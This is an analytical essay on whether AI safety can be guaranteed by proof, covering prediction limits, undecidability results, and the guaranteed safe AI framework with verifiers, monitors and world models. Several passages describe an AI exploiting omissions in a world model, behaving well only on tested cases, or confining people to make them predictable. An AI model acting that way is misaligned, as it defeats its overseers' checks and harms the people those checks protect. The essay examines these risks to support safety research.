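Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested more directly how predictable people are. Their paper, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, reports the Fragile Families Challenge, a prediction contest they organised using data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes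 for the family when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They also received the outcomes for half of the families to train their algorithms. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back.

Accuracy was measured with *R*², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best scores among the 160 teams were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the prediction removes a fifth of the squared error left by guessing the average. Most of the data hardly helped, since a simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so a more sophisticated algorithm would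 probably not have done much better.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out what had gone wrong with the grades. Let *X* be everything that the survey recorded about a child, *Y* the actual grade and *f*(*X*) the predicted one. The expected squared error has two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²].

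The term E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] measures how much outcomes differ among children with identical survey answers. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because no algorithm can remove it without new variables. The remaining term is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for children with those answers.

The interviews revealed several causes of irreducible error. Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last survey that the algorithms could use, her father died and her mother became depressed. Charles normally did well at his online school, but in the term that counted he attended from the basement, where he played video games. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 and he got 1.75. Hennessey told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available but greatly understated how distant they were.

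More variables would capture some of this, but they make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so almost every child has a combination that no other child shares.

Both the contest and the interviews concern individual American teenagers, and Salganik and colleagues warn that predictability may differ for other outcomes and other groups. A superintelligence would also have far more data than a survey. "Irreducible" error is irreducible only with the variables at hand, and *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues against treating the boundary between reducible and irreducible error as fixed, since new data and methods keep moving it. Someone with medical records might have foreseen the death of Bella's father, but it is hard to think of a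 record that would have revealed in advance that Charles would move to the basement. The contest is strong evidence that nobody has a good model of individual lives, but it can't settle whether one is possible.

### Forecasts of world events

A guarantee of outcomes for humanity needs to cover decades at least, and few people have tested forecasts over such periods. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked for lessons in past forecasting exercises and found few. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, and the forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

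In a rare exception, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts in 1988 and 1997 for probabilities of events up to 25 years ahead. The questions covered which countries possess nuclear weapons and where national borders run, both of which change, but slowly. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checked the answers once the 25 years were up. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy declined with time, and declined faster on topics where expertise had not helped with the short-range forecasts either.

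This is some evidence against the view that nobody can know anything about politics 25 years ahead, but it is weak because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. Tetlock and colleagues also picked the topics to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and they suggest that nobody could name the American president 25 years in advance. Some participants also estimated the risk of nuclear war over 100 years, and nobody can score those estimates until 2097.

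AI systems have recently become very good at shorter-term forecasts. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, still put human professionals ahead of AI and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth, and that the winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

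The cup covers four months, with questions about things like the price of crude oil. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over years. For comparison, Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which the best human forecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away.

An outcome guarantee needs not only longer-range forecasts but also forecasts of what will happen if the AI follows a certain policy. Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about what will happen anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", and that the experts consulted still considered them weaker at these than top human forecasters. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute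 now test such questions in Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, because they can load a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real society.

Tournaments also reward accuracy on average, so a forecaster can win despite missing a few rare events. A proof of survival depends mainly on predicting rare events correctly. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of a thousand unrelated disasters. If the true chance is 0.3%, about three will happen instead of one, but the error would barely affect its score. Over a century, an error like that could invalidate the guarantee.

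### A superintelligence inside the model

The premise that a superintelligence would change society's dynamics has good support. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the algorithms learned from families similar to those they had to predict, over the same years, and still predicted poorly. Nobody has data on a society that contains a superintelligence. Tetlock and colleagues also found evidence that expertise is fragile. The specialists' advantage disappeared when the old forecasts were rescored as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, although it grew when they were rescored as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons. Experts may understand the ordinary course of events well and still be no better than anyone else once something extraordinary happens.

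Astral Codex Ten writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and gives the example of a 5% forecast for AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. Some experts see this as a single run of bad luck, since all AI abilities tend to improve together. Either way, a world model for the outcome theorem would have to include the inventions of an AI much cleverer than the modellers, who would probably need the AI itself to come up with them.

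However, changing a system's dynamics can also make it easier to predict. An autopilot keeps a ship on course through unpredictable waves by repeatedly measuring and correcting the ship's heading. The horizon equation describes errors that nobody corrects. If the AI keeps observing humanity and steering it away from danger, a mistaken prediction about next year's elections might not matter for survival.

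Steering, however, works only while there is time to correct a mistake, and extinction is irreversible. The AI would also need great power over people to steer them reliably. People sedated in a bunker would be far easier to predict than a free society, where the AI would have to anticipate the plans of many inventors and rebels. A designer who cared only about finishing the proof would therefore have a reason to prefer confining and sedating people.

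### Bounds that hold without a detailed forecast

The best reply to the practical argument is that a proof need not follow the path of events. For example, a simple chaotic system called Bernoulli's shift takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops whatever stands before the decimal point, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4 and then 0.8. Each step doubles any error, so even if you know the first number to fifteen decimal places, you can't predict where between 0 and 1 it will be after about 50 steps. But you can prove that it will still be between 0 and 1, even after a billion steps, because each step keeps it there. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) likewise treats chaotic motion as confined to a bounded region, although nobody can predict the path within it.

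Even perfect evidence that society is chaotic would rule out only detailed forecasts, not a proof of a coarse statement like "humanity survives". To rule out such a proof, the critic would have to show that no useful bound exists or argue from undecidability, which is a matter of logic rather than data. The supporter of outcome guarantees has to name a bound on society that would be enough for the proof.

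Statistical regularities might make a society easier to model. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate the average of a group well even when its members are unpredictable. Suppose a million people each have a 1% chance of dying this year, independently of each other. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 100, so an insurer can be nearly certain that the total will lie between 9,500 and 10,500 without knowing who will die. Such regularities can last for decades. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was within about 4% of the true figure.

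The insurer's calculation assumes that deaths are independent, but a pandemic or a war kills many people for the same reason. If deaths really were independent, the chance of everybody dying in the same year would be 0.01 multiplied by itself eight billion times, and nobody would worry about extinction. The population forecast likewise assumed that births and deaths would go on much as before. Both models describe how people have behaved so far, and an AI that can design new pathogens or new ideologies could make either of them wrong.

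The laws of physics are more dependable. Whatever the AI invents, it will not send a signal faster than light, and a data centre will not use more energy than it receives. But nearly all such laws set upper limits on quantities, while guaranteeing survival requires a lower limit on the number of people. An upper limit on what the AI can make helps only if harm is roughly proportional to the amount. This is true of conventional explosives but not of a virus, which can multiply from a tiny initial quantity.

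Physics sets a lower limit on how soon an AI could harm distant people. If people lived in a self-sufficient colony ten light-years away, nothing an AI on Earth did today could hurt them for ten years, and proving this would require no social science. No such colony exists, and distance gives no comparable protection to people who share a planet with the AI. A bound on the harm to them would have to come from the AI's surroundings, such as which machines it can operate, which materials they contain, and who can stop them. That bound would still depend on claims about the physical world, but engineers can measure the machines involved.

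## Whether logic rules such proofs out

Some computer scientists argue that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, even with complete data, for the same reason that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If they are right, the forum critic doesn't need any evidence about societies. And because the argument is about programs, it would undermine the agent guarantee as much as the outcome guarantee.

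### Rice's theorem and the harm checker

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything that programs do. Number all possible programs, and write φₓ for the function that program *x* computes. (The function may have no value for some inputs, because the program may run forever on them.) Let *P* be any set of such functions that includes at least one of them but not all. Rice's theorem then reads:

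> No algorithm can determine, for every program *x*, whether φₓ belongs to *P*.

For example, *P* could contain all the functions that never output a lethal dose of a drug. The theorem applies only to what a program computes. Questions about its text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, are easy to answer.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. They suppose that somebody has a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), which determines whether program *R* will harm humans if it receives the input *D*, a description of the state of the world. For any program *T* and input *I*, they then construct a program called HaltHarm, which does the following:

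1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Run HarmHumans, a routine that harms humans and takes a finite time.

The first step is harmless, because *T* has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm reaches the second step only if *T* stops, so

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) is true if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

A checker that worked for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

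Suppose *T* searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. HaltHarm then harms people only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Mathematicians have been trying to prove this conjecture since 1742, and such a checker would have to settle it along with every similar question.

The reduction is valid, but it treats harming humans as a single routine that everyone already recognises as harmful. It therefore does not address how a program's output might injure somebody through medicine, politics or any other route.

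### Programs designed to be provable

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers want to know about the program they are building, not about arbitrary programs. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable.

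One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now shows that individual cases of an undecidable problem can still be settled. A busy beaver is a program of a given size that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues noted that, for about 40 programs with only five internal states, every attempt to prove that they run forever had failed. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

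Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, so a proof about this one machine seems to require judging every program. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that one that ran them indiscriminately would hardly be intelligent.

The assumption also rules out less than it appears to. The seL4 kernel runs any program a user gives it, and its proof still holds because it shows that the kernel limits what those programs can affect. Suppose the medical AI may run any simulation but can order chemicals only through a short piece of fixed code that rejects everything on a list of nerve agents. Nobody can say in general which simulations will finish, but a proof that the code never orders a listed substance doesn't depend on knowing that.

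The definition of containment also matters. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and *allows it to act otherwise*. A more cautious gatekeeper would run a program only after finding a proof that it meets the specification. If the logic is sound, this gatekeeper would never run a program that violates the specification, though it would reject some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that some small rate of error remains even in the best case, but all of this gatekeeper's errors would be such rejections.

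Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence restricted enough to verify would help against epidemics or poverty. That may be true, but it isn't a theorem. In their 2016 preprint they claimed that containment is impossible, but in the published version they claim this only of "total containment".

The reply to them also has limits, because a particular program may have no proof. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and harms people if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove this. (The related Löb's theorem causes trouble for an AI that relies on its own proofs.) Nobody has a reason to build such a program, and CSER points out that making a program unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. But CSER also grants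 that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. For that reason alone, an AI designed without proofs in mind could be impractical to verify.

Designing for provability does more for the agent guarantee than for the outcome guarantee, because nobody designed the rest of the world to be provable. Suppose a government set its missiles to launch if the Goldbach search found a counterexample. Proving that humanity survives forever would require proving the conjecture, but to prove that it survives the next century, it would be enough to check the numbers that the computer can reach by then. With a fixed horizon and a finite model, an exhaustive search would answer every question of this kind.

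Searching every possible state would usually take far too long. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, or about 10^2,466. Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that checking an AI's safety is coNP-complete, which would mean that no method is fast in every case unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. But such results concern the worst case. The seL4 team didn't search through the states of their kernel, because invariants let them reason about all the states at once.

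### Yampolskiy's case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly that advanced AI is both unpredictable and unverifiable. His argument for unpredictability is that if people could always predict what a superintelligence will decide, they could make the same decisions themselves. They would then be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the assumption that it is a superintelligence.

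This objection applies to predictions of each decision, which a proof doesn't need. A weak chess player can't predict the next move of a strong chess program, or he would be a strong player himself, but he can still be confident that the program will beat him. If the program chooses every move from a list of legal ones, a programmer can also prove that it will never move a rook diagonally. The sample agent guarantee is similar, since it specifies the criterion by which the AI chooses but not what it will choose.

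Yampolskiy's argument for unverifiability starts from an infinite regress, in which a proof is only as trustworthy as the person or program that verified it, and each verifier needs verification in turn. He is right that this rules out certainty. In practice, the chain can stop at a small proof checker, like the one available for seL4's proof, which leaves far less doubt than the specification does. Yampolskiy also thinks self-improving software makes the regress worse, because a verified system may soon turn into a different one.

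### An AI that never makes a false claim

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. Their definitions are as follows:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

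For the proof, let *A* be an AI that judges whether programs always stop. (The full proof also covers an *A* that uses randomness or sometimes fails to finish.) Write a program *G* that does the following:

1. Ask *A* whether *G* always stops.
2. If *A* answers yes, run forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If *A* answers that *G* stops, *G* runs forever. If *A* answers that *G* runs forever, *G* stops. Both answers are false, so a safe *A* must answer "don't know", and *G* then stops. Anybody who trusts *A* can use this reasoning to prove that *G* stops, but *A* cannot give that answer. Since a human can solve a problem that *A* cannot, *A* is not an AGI.

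The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on its definitions. Under them, an AI is not an AGI if it misses even one question, including a question somebody built out of the AI itself. Humans fail in the same way. If *G* takes its answer from Alice instead of *A*, then Bob, who knows that Alice is never wrong, can prove that *G* stops. Alice can't say so without making it false, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. *A* could even write out the whole argument, as long as it doesn't give *G* the one-word answer *G* is waiting for.

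Safety in this sense also has little to do with consequences. An AI that gives terrorists flawless instructions for making nerve gas counts as safe, while one that gets the date of a battle wrong does not. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their definitions are strict and that looser ones may be compatible. In the later version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, they call the first property "accuracy" and the third "human-level reasoning", terms that describe the theorem much better. They also add a result about an AI that judges whether other programs enter "harmful" states, but somebody has labelled those states as harmful beforehand.

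The theorem does weaken the hope that one AI could certify all the others, because such a certifier has blind spots, even with time limits. For every limit of *T* steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it won't stop within *T* steps. The certifier must answer "don't know" about this program unless the certifier itself runs for nearly *T* steps. This is a nuisance rather than a danger if people refuse to run any program the certifier is unsure about.

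### Checking a system that keeps changing

Gumbau Mezquita's preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) turns Yampolskiy's worry about self-improving software into theorems. He represents self-modification by a rule Φ that takes the number of a program and returns the number of its successor. As in Rice's theorem, a program counts as safe if the function it computes belongs to a given set. He proves that if Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. He concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if it has stopped changing what it computes.

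The conclusion is too strong. Suppose the medical AI rewrites itself every night, except for a final piece of code that caps every prescription at the maximum safe dose. What it computes may change every day, but it never prescribes an overdose, and one proof covers all future nights. Here Φ never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ avoids the result, but with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. The theorem doesn't establish how large that loss would be, which remains an open question. Even without the restriction, the theorem concerns all possible programs, so someone might still prove that the successors of one particular program stay safe.

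He also claims that practical checks must fail. He defines a bounded verification scheme as one that bases its verdict at each stage *t* only on how the system behaves on a finite set of inputs *O*(*t*). The scheme is faithful if it approves whenever everything it has observed is correct. For every faithful scheme, he constructs an evolving system that passes at every stage but is never safe. At stage *t*, the system behaves correctly on the inputs in *O*(*t*) and incorrectly on all others.

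Gumbau Mezquita argues that a verifier must confine itself to a finite sample of a program's behaviour because it has to finish in finite time. This is a good argument against relying on tests, since an AI that knew which cases the examiners would try could behave well on those and badly on others. But a "verifier" defined this way never reads the program, so the argument doesn't apply to formal verification. No finite set of tests can establish that a program that doubles any whole number it receives will always output an even number. Anyone who reads the code can prove it in a line, so a verifier can finish in finite time without relying on a sample.

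His version of the regress has a similar weakness. He holds that an AGI's supervisor must itself be an AGI, which then needs its own supervisor. But a simple program can check a proof that took a genius to find. He concedes that the checker would remain fast in a design where the AI has to attach a proof of safety to each action. He objects that the AI would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long, but the builders might accept that limitation.

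These theorems, like those of Panigrahy and Sharan, don't cover the consequences of outputs. *P* is a set of functions from inputs to outputs, and whether an output kills anybody depends on who acts on it.

### Discoveries that nobody can foresee

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of human history. He reasoned that history depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict by scientific methods because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". To show that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, he argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. If physicists could work out in full today what they will discover in 2050, they would already have discovered it.

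This argument is more pressing for a superintelligence, because the people who write the world model cannot foresee what the superintelligence will invent. It might well foresee what human scientists will discover, as a teacher can foresee what her pupils will find in an experiment.

Popper rejected only predictions of historical developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. He thought that economists, for example, could still predict what happens under given conditions. His argument also allows statements that hold whatever anyone discovers, such as the limits set by the laws of physics. An outcome guarantee needs a statement of this kind about survival. Popper's argument rules out reaching one by forecasting the next century's technology, but it doesn't show that none exists.

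### Predictions that change what they predict

People can also read a forecast about themselves and change what they do. If health officials announce that most of the population will catch the flu, many will stay at home and the forecast will turn out too high. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that this effect doesn't rule out reliable published forecasts about a society.

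Write *p* for the published forecast, as a share between 0 and 1, and *f*(*p*) for the share that actually results once people have reacted. The forecast comes true if *f*(*p*) = *p*, and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Suppose that the reaction to the flu forecast is

*f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*.

| Published forecast | Share that falls ill |
|---|---|
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |

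A forecast of 50% comes true, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The officials have to publish the number that will be correct once everyone has reacted to it.

Such a number exists whenever *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* cannot be negative at *p* = 0 or positive at *p* = 1. It changes without jumps as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so it must be zero somewhere. The same reasoning applies to the case that interested Simon, elections in which some voters join the side leading in the polls and others rally to the underdog.

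If the outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose the government imposes a lockdown whenever officials forecast that at least 50% of people will fall ill. A forecast below 50% leads to no lockdown and 80% of people falling ill, while a forecast of 50% or more leads to a lockdown and 20% falling ill, so any published forecast will be wrong. The program *G* defeats its certifier in the same way, by doing the opposite of the verdict.

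When millions of people each react at a slightly different point, their combined response is nearly continuous, whereas a single decision-maker with a threshold changes course abruptly. A superintelligence that runs a large part of the economy would be a single decision-maker. Even where a fixed point exists, the officials can find it only if they know *f*, and knowing how a whole population responds to an announcement is again a question for social science.

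As with chaotic systems, bounds are more reliable than exact forecasts. "No more than 80% will fall ill" is true in both flu examples, whichever forecast the officials publish. An outcome guarantee is also a bound, but people may react to the guarantee itself. Hospital managers who read a proof that the medical AI is harmless may dismiss the pharmacists who check its prescriptions. If the world model assumed that the pharmacists would be there, the proof no longer applies. To remain valid, the proof would have to include the dismissals in the model or establish the guarantee for a hospital without pharmacists. The agent guarantee avoids this problem because it holds for every input the AI might receive, including news of the proof.

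## Guarantees that hold relative to a model of the world

The most developed attempt to prove claims about outcomes is the guaranteed safe AI framework, which Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out in 2024. They want dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they compare the field today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers then developed a better theory of structures, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

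The framework combines a world model and a specification with a verifier, which produces a proof or another numerical guarantee that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

### What the definition requires

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if it meets three criteria:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
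2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and over-approximates them where feasible.

The guarantee in the second criterion may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the right value the longer the computer runs. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and want at least grade 8 for a strong guarantee. At that grade, people can stop the verifier after a finite time and know how many possibilities it has not covered.

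The third criterion is much harder to meet than the other two, and how hard it is depends on the specification. If a chip must never output a certain number, the model only has to cover effects within the chip, but for human survival it has to cover every possible cause of extinction. The verifier compares the AI with the model and has no access to the world, so the modellers have to judge whether the model covers everything relevant.

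The formal version makes the framework more precise. Let *S* be the set of states of the world, *A* the set of actions and *O* the set of observations. A world model is a function

*m*: *S* × *A* → 𝒫(Δ(*O* × *S*)).

Here Δ(*O* × *S*) is the set of all probability distributions over the next observation and state, and 𝒫 means that the model returns a set of such distributions. The model can therefore allow several distributions for a given state and action instead of specifying a single one. The verifier computes or estimates how well the AI's policy satisfies the specification in this model, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

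The function *m* describes what may follow from each state but not which state the world is in now. The definition has no separate place for this starting state, so the specification has to supply it. For example, it could require that the property hold from every state compatible with the available measurements. Dickson complains that the framework covers the collection of such data only in a footnote, although it is often the most difficult and expensive part of modelling a real system.

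### Over-approximation on a small example

Suppose an AI gives a hospital patient a painkiller every hour, and more than 10 units in the body at once are dangerous. The actual level depends on the patient's liver, on meals, and on whether a nurse gives an extra dose. Nobody can predict all this, but a proof is possible anyway:

1. Replace the body with a range. In each hour it clears at least 20% of the drug, and possibly all of it.
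2. Replace the nurse with a range. Each hour she adds anything from 0 to 1 unit, for whatever reason.
3. Check with medical evidence that real patients and nurses stay within these ranges.
4. Limit the AI to 1 unit an hour and look for an invariant. If an hour begins with at most 8 units in the body, the peak is at most 8 + 1 + 1 = 10. The body then clears at least 20%, which leaves at most 8 for the start of the next hour.

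A patient who starts with at most 8 units will therefore never have more than 10, however long the treatment lasts. The proof holds for every sequence of meals and extra doses within the ranges, so it doesn't require predicting them.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for modelling people. The world model can list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They call the formal counterpart of the example's third step a sound abstraction, meaning that the simplified system must be able to match whatever the detailed system can do in one step. The seL4 team proved this relation between their code and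 their specification, but here one side is a physical system, which can't be loaded into a theorem prover.

The ranges must not be too wide. If the nurse could add up to 3 units an hour, the level could exceed 10 in the fifth hour even if the AI gave nothing, so no rule for the AI could be proved to prevent this. Ranges that are too narrow are more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds. If a patient who starts with 8 units takes a second medicine that reduces hourly clearance to 10%, and the model omits this, the level may reach 11 in the second hour even though the AI follows the verified rule exactly.

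### A checker that admits only proved actions

The AI in this scheme can remain a black box, because Dalrymple and colleagues put the verifier between the AI and the world. No output gets through without the verifier's approval. In the hospital, the AI proposes a dose *u* when the patient has *x* units in the body. The checker assumes that the nurse will add a full unit and admits the dose only if

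*x* + *u* + 1 ≤ 10.

A patient with 5 units can receive up to 4 more from the AI, and a patient with 8 can receive only one. If the AI asks for too much, the checker gives nothing, which is always safe because no hour begins with more than 8 units. The reason for the request doesn't affect the checker's decision, so a superintelligence can't get a larger dose approved than a simple program can. For more complicated actions, the AI would have to supply a proof with its request, and the checker would only have to verify the proof.

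When outcomes are uncertain, the checker can admit an action if the proved probability of violating the specification is small enough. Over many actions, these probabilities add up:

P(any violation) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₙ*.

If the risk from each action is bounded by 10⁻⁹, the bound for a million actions is 0.1%. A checker meant to protect people for a century therefore needs a limit on total risk for the whole period, and has to start rejecting actions once that limit is reached.

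Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong while the AI is running. For the patient whose body clears only 10% an hour, a monitor would measure 9 units after the first hour. The model rules this out, so the monitor would stop the AI's doses. The nurse could still add one unit an hour, but the level would never rise above 10. Monitoring works here because the first sign of the error comes before the harm. It would not work for a pathogen that causes its first symptoms after everybody has caught it. Some systems, such as a self-driving car on a motorway, can't simply stop, so they need a backup controller that can bring them to a safe state.

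### Grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if somebody succeeded in building them:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed |
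| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world. |

A single system can combine models of different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might model an AI's sensors at Level 5 but say that this rigour is out of reach for social phenomena. A theorem about humanity's survival would depend on social phenomena, so it would be only as reliable as its model of people, which would be at Level 2 or Level 3.

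Level 4 depends on known physics being accurate. In reply to Dickson, Steve Omohundro cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that current theories cover everything in ordinary experience. They hold for energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10 electronvolts. Another participant objected that somebody who knew only quantum field theory could not work out how water freezes under pressure, because scientists get from particles to materials by combining theory with measurements at many levels. Both can be right, since the laws may be complete even if calculating a hospital ward's behavior from its particles is hopeless. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation required to be immense.

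Omohundro answered with a bound that needs no simulation. The total energy *E* of a weight on a frictionless spring never changes, so the weight's displacement can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*), where *k* is the spring's stiffness. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that complex systems built from neural networks can be simplified so neatly. Applying Omohundro's answer to society would require a quantity that constrains society as energy constrains the weight, and that also bears on survival.

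Dalrymple and colleagues argue for using a world model partly because tests become less reliable over long periods as conditions change. For example, human drivers may behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so a failure rate from a million test miles may no longer apply. A world model can include aggressive drivers from the start, but only if the modellers think of them.

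### The chance that the model leaves something out

A proof inside a model therefore leaves two sources of risk. Let ε be the proved bound on the probability of disaster inside the model, and let δ be the probability that the model omits a relevant path at some point during the whole period of the guarantee. If the model is complete, the probability of disaster is at most ε. If it is incomplete, the theorem sets no limit, and disaster could be certain. Together,

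P(disaster) ≤ (1 − δ) × ε + δ × 1 ≤ ε + δ.

With ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1%, and almost all of it comes from δ. A proof that made ε a thousand times smaller would barely change the bound, whereas halving δ would roughly halve it. The value of δ is an unproved estimate of how likely the modellers are to have missed something.

People could base this estimate on the record of similar models. By the rule for repeated trials, if 300 comparable models had each lasted for the full period without a relevant omission, we could be 95% confident that δ is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million such models. A manufacturer of infusion pumps might collect a few hundred cases, but there is no comparable record for models of a superintelligence's effects on the world, because there is only one Earth and no superintelligence has existed on it.

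The bound may be too pessimistic, because most omissions are harmless. If an omitted path leads to disaster with probability *q*, the total risk is at most ε + δ*q*. For a bridge, *q* may be small. An AI that searches for effective plans is different, because it does not pick its plans at random. Suppose one in a thousand of the plans the checker would admit exploits an omission. An AI that looks through ten thousand independent plans will almost certainly find at least one that does, and it may prefer that plan if the omission makes it look better. For example, a drug might score highest because the model omits its worst side effect.

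Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. One of their three answers is that the model should include its own uncertainty, for instance as a distribution over several world models. This is sensible, but all of those models may be wrong, and that possibility still counts toward δ.

They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This answer is weaker because an AI that wants to start an epidemic needs only one pathogen that works, and it can try again if the first fails, but the proof needs a model that covers every pathogen and every other route to disaster.

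Proponents' best defense of these guarantees is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. But some approaches have to assume more than others, and an explicit assumption can still be false.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the framework only shifts the problem, since developers still have to convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a software testing library with about a million users, and likes formal verification as one method among several. He would rather developers work directly on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

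A list of threats can also have omissions, so δ applies to it too. A proof protects against mistakes in reasoning from the list to the conclusion. If an informal argument has a 5% chance of containing such a mistake and δ is 1%, a proof lowers the bound from about 6% to about 1%. If δ were 20%, the proof would lower the bound from about 25% to about 20%, a much smaller relative improvement.

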